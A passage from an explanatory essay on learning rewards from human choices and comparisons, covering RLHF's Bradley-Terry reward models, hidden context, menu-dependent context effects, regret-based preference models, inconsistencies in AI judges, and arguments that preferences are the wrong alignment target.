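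Few methods have been tested with real people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review by Muslimani and Taylor of methods published between 2012 and 2024 for learning rewards from people's preferences. Researchers had tested fewer than half of these methods on anyone but themselves. In the paper's own study, eight people rated examples of a program's behaviour. Unlike simulated raters, they often gave different ratings to examples that earned similar amounts under the task's built-in reward. These differences could be noise or could reflect something people care about that the built-in reward leaves out.

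Another option is to train people to compare examples of behaviour in the way the learner's model assumes, as researchers did in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Training them to judge how far each example fell short of the best possible behaviour led to near-optimal results more often than no such training. Training them to add up the rewards within each example led to comparatively poor results. The approach may suit paid raters, but it can't help a learner that has only records of what people did in daily life.

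### Uncertainty and better questions

A learner can also consider several models at once, as Evans and colleagues' program did. Suppose the learner gives equal probability to expected utility, which makes the weekend worth £186, and to the correct weighting function, which makes it worth £100. The average is £143, so the learner turns down the offer at £150, but it would still accept one at £140 and lose the woman £40.

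Keeping both models is more useful for choosing the next question. The learner should ask whether she would pay £150 for the weekend outright. With β at 0.1 per pound, expected utility predicts a 3% chance that she refuses, and the weighting model a 99% chance. A single refusal raises the probability of the weighting model from 50% to 97%. Asking again about £18.60 and the 10% chance would not help, because both models predict a 50–50 choice.

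The price in the question matters, since both models predict that she would gladly pay £20. Similarly, *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that when people trade off two kinds of mistake, their preferences are easier to identify from more uncertain decisions, even if they don't decide optimally. A doctor who sees only clear-cut cases will treat the sick and send the healthy home, whichever mistake she considers worse, but her decisions in doubtful cases show how she weighs the two.

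Questions of this kind can only help the learner choose among the models on the list. Suppose the woman overvalued the 10% chance because she had to name a price for it, and neither model allows for that. More answers may then make the learner confident in whichever model is less wrong.

We also can't tell from her answers whether the weighting is a mistake. A program with the correct weighting function still couldn't determine whether to buy her a 10% chance of the weekend for £15. That chance is worth £18.60 to her if the weighting reflects something she cares about, and £10 if it's a mistake.

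## Learning from human comparisons of AI outputs

Developers of language models usually ask people for judgments instead of inferring goals from their actions. They show a rater two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. These judgments are easier to interpret than an action such as taking a bus, but turning them into a reward function still requires a choice rule, and the usual rule doesn't account for context.

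### One score per answer

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score r. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry rule, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is the logit rule for a menu of two options. The developer estimates the scores by maximum likelihood, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

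The rule assumes that each answer has a single score, which doesn't depend on what it is compared with or who is judging. For example, if raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the rule implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time.

### The same raters, two different winners

Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, that the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and that nobody makes mistakes.

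| Pair | Choice of the 60% | Choice of the 40% | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | A | B | A wins 60% |
| A and C | A | C | A wins 60% |
| B and C | B | B | B wins 100% |

If the developer asks about all three pairs equally often, B's win rates add up to 1.4, A's to 1.2 and C's to 0.4. The Bradley–Terry fit matches these totals, so it gives B the top score. With C's score set at 0, A gets about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The fitted model predicts that raters prefer B to A 58% of the time, although 60% prefer A.

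A comes out ahead if the developer asks only about A and B, or if all three pairs appear but A and B are compared more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. The raters and their preferences are the same in every case, and collecting more answers would not change the result. As with the laboratory gambles, the question set determines which function the fit returns.

These comparisons also can't show which answer is better for the raters as a whole. Suppose we could measure each answer's value to each rater on a scale from 0 to 1. If the larger group values A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the smaller group values A at 0 and B at 1, the averages are 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B. The table would look the same if the larger group instead valued B at 0.1 and the smaller group valued A at 0.8, but the averages would then be 0.92 for A and 0.46 for B.

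### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In the example, the hidden context is the rater's group. It could also be the instructions she received, the day of the week, or a momentary error of judgment.

They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by the average share of comparisons they win. That share is 70% for B and 60% for A. As with many voting rules, raters can benefit from lying. If a little over a third of the raters who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, A would get the top score.

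The Borda count also largely ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps most users but badly harms a few.

Hidden context can distort the ranking when it affects some answers more than others. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer independently, the fit normally ranks the answers by their average utility. In one simulation, the options were numbered from 0 to 1. Those below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone, while those above were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability. An option at 0.9 was therefore worth 0.9 on average, but its Borda count was 0.5, the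 same as an option worth 0.4 to everyone. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count.

The researchers then used a public dataset in which raters had compared pairs of answers, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They also tried a method that estimates a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The cautious version scores an answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution.

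| Reward model | Comparisons used | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scores higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method could also detect that something was missing from the combined data. It could attribute 63% of the variation in utility to the answers themselves for the helpfulness data and 53% for the harmlessness data, but only 41% for the two together. Estimating distributions did not by itself make the model safer. The model improved because the researchers chose to be cautious about answers with widely varying scores, which was a judgment about what the chatbot should do rather than something they recovered from the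 comparisons.

A wide distribution also doesn't show why raters disagree. They may hold firm but different opinions, or they may have no opinion and answer at random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that reward models may learn random answers and effects of wording as if they were values. It accepts that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and its concern is greater for open-ended or value-laden questions. Asking the same raters again a few weeks later would help distinguish firm opinions from random answers, since people without a real opinion tend not to repeat their answers.

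### When a third option changes the choice between two

Even one rater's choices can violate the one-score assumption. Researchers have identified three common ways that adding an option changes how people choose between the existing ones.

In the attraction effect, people who are choosing between A and B pick B more often when a third option is added that is plainly worse than B but not plainly worse than A. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trip to Paris and a trip to London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. The organizer then adds a trip to London without coffee, and 40% now choose London with coffee. Under the one-score rule, adding an option can't increase another option's share, so London with coffee could not rise above 30%. A mixture of people with different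 fixed rankings can't explain the rise either, because anyone who picks that trip from the three would also pick it from the original two.

Under the compromise effect, which also appears in price lists, people tend to choose options in the middle. *Comparison-Based Choices* (2017) describes people who choose a good product for $15 over a mediocre one for $10 and an excellent one for $20. When an outstanding product for $25 replaces the mediocre one, they tend to choose the excellent one. To explain both choices, the good product would need a higher score than the excellent one in the first menu and a lower score in the second.

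In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles, as when two similar candidates split the vote. Suppose 40% of people choose A and 60% choose B, and then a near copy of B is added. If B's supporters divide evenly between B and the copy, A keeps its 40% and becomes the most popular choice. Under the one-score rule, A's share would fall to 25%, because the copy would take the same proportion from A as from B. Unlike the attraction effect, the similarity effect can happen in a group whose members all have fixed preferences, so it may be another case of hidden context.

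### Models that allow for context

One remedy is to let the menu change how much each feature of an option matters. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) introduced the linear context logit (LCL), which gives each feature a base weight and adjusts it according to the average features of the menu. If expensive menus make people care more about quality, for instance, the model can learn this from their choices, but it doesn't explain why the weights change.

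De Peuter and colleagues started from an explanation proposed by the psychologist Andrew Howes and others, in which a person has a stable utility function but can only estimate each option's utility roughly. She also compares the options one attribute at a time, judging, sometimes wrongly, which is better or whether they are about the same. She combines both kinds of evidence and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Seeing that London with coffee beats London without it gives her more reason to think the trip with coffee is good. Comparing it with Paris gives her no such clear evidence, so including London without coffee among the options makes London with coffee more attractive.

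Calculating this model's predictions exactly is too slow for learning preferences, because it involves every impression the person might have had. De Peuter and colleagues therefore trained one neural network to estimate the utilities the person would infer and another to predict the person's choices. They call the result the Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate (CRCS). A second version, LC-CRCS, adds the changing weights of LCL.

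The models were tested on four sets of human choices. People chose among three hotels, picked the more geographically compact of two voting districts, chose among six hypothetical cars, or judged which of three rental properties was the best value. The table shows each model's total error in predicting choices not used to fit it, so lower is better.

| Choices | Bradley–Terry | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
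| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

LC-CRCS significantly outperformed Bradley–Terry and LCL on every set except the cars, where LCL did best. De Peuter and colleagues suspect they had too few examples of cars to train their networks well. LC-CRCS reduced the error of Bradley–Terry by only about 1 to 6%. The hotel and property menus were designed to produce context effects, which may be weaker in ordinary choices.

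The difference was much larger when the researchers checked the utility functions themselves. Small groups of people had separately ranked six sets of voting districts. Bradley–Terry scores ordered about 58% of pairs the same way as these rankings, compared with 64% for LCL, 76% for LC-CRCS and 81% for CRCS. Yet CRCS had predicted the choices between districts less well than LCL, so once again the model that predicted choices better was worse at recovering what people valued. However, six sets of rankings are a small test, and the researchers had used prior knowledge to keep the parameters of CRCS within a plausible range.

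CRCS is harder to apply to language models. Someone would first have to describe each answer by a list of features, and CRCS doesn't model the work of reading and interpreting a long text. It also needs menus of a fixed size.

### Context effects in AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and these judges also break the one-score rule. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked two versions of Meta's Llama 3 to rank three answers, then replaced one answer and asked again. When the replacement was listed last, the swap reversed the order of the other two answers in 7% of cases for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller one. When it was listed first, the figures were 13.5% and 17%, so position matters as well as content. In pairwise comparisons, the judges' preferences were circular in 8 to 11% of cases, such as preferring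 A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Tripathi and colleagues also rewrote the losing answer in a pair to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. Four AI judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when they compared the answers directly, but 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. Comparing answers side by side seems to draw attention to small differences in style. Separate scores also have a weakness, because judges may use the scale differently.

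Removing an option can have similar effects. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example of a language model answering a survey question about the importance of family. The model gives "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. Removing "not at all important", which had almost no probability, changes these figures to 75% and 15%. The ratio between them falls from 12 to 5, but the one-score rule requires it to stay the same.

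These results come from machines, so they don't show how often human raters do the same. But a reward model trained on an AI judge's comparisons would inherit that judge's inconsistencies.

### Judging the decision or the result

The one-score rule also leaves open what the score measures. When raters compare short clips of a robot or a game, developers usually assume that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If chance plays no part,

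regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the most reward a player can still collect from a given position.

Suppose a van is five steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip the van moves two steps closer, and in the other it moves two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

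The usual model can also make the reward impossible to identify. If every step had a reward of 1 instead of -1, both clips would total 2, and the model would predict the same choices. But a van that receives 1 per step should avoid the goal for ever. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the best behaviour, while comparisons based on total reward may not.

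They tested both models with 1,812 choices from 50 online workers, who had learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game. The regret model assigned people's choices a geometric mean probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the usual model. It also led to near-optimal play more often when there were few comparisons. Both models led to near-optimal play when there were many, but only after the researchers had collected extra comparisons to help the usual model. The regret model also relies on a demanding assumption, that raters know what a good player would do and can therefore judge how far a move falls short.

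*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports experiments on training people to fit the assumed model. It also reports experiments in which people saw each clip's total reward or regret on screen, and their choices moved towards whichever number they saw. Changing only the question had smaller and less predictable effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards total reward, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. In a game with an element of chance, a question meant to make people think about expected results moved choices significantly towards regret instead.

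The researchers could check these effects because they had taught everyone the rewards. Nobody knows the true reward for a good answer to an open-ended question, so a developer who trains raters can't easily tell whether the raters are expressing their own preferences more clearly or adopting the developer's. The choice between regret and total reward matters little when raters compare single answers, as they usually do in language-model training, but it would matter more for long conversations or tasks with many steps.

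### Preferences as the wrong target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that better models of choice would not solve the main problem. In their view, people construct preferences from values and reasons. A score records the resulting preference but not the reasons for it, so it is a poor guide to what someone would want in a new situation. A single score also implies that any two options can be ranked, but someone choosing between a democratic country where she would risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may have no ranking. Her preferences may also change over the years, leaving it unclear which ones an assistant should serve.

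They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, which the people affected would have to agree on. A good assistant, for example, would help the woman understand her options without pretending to know which is best.

Their proposal still allows reward models. They accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people will trade cost against comfort. They also observe that raters in language-model training usually judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, rather than report what they personally want, so the raters' comparisons are already evidence about a standard.

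De Peuter and colleagues partly answer the claim that preferences are constructed. If context effects can arise when a person with stable preferences perceives her options imprecisely, a reversal in her choices doesn't prove that she has no stable preferences. This answer doesn't cover options that she can't rank, or preferences that change over a lifetime.

Changing the target also leaves the estimation problem unsolved. Suppose the 60% and the 40% in the earlier example rank the answers by helpfulness instead of personal taste. The developer still has to combine their judgments, and whether A or B counts as more helpful still depends on how often raters compare each with C. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes give more weight to certain raters, such as those a harmful answer would hurt most. The developer would then be choosing explicitly how to combine the judgments, but couldn't tell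 from the comparisons which choice is right.
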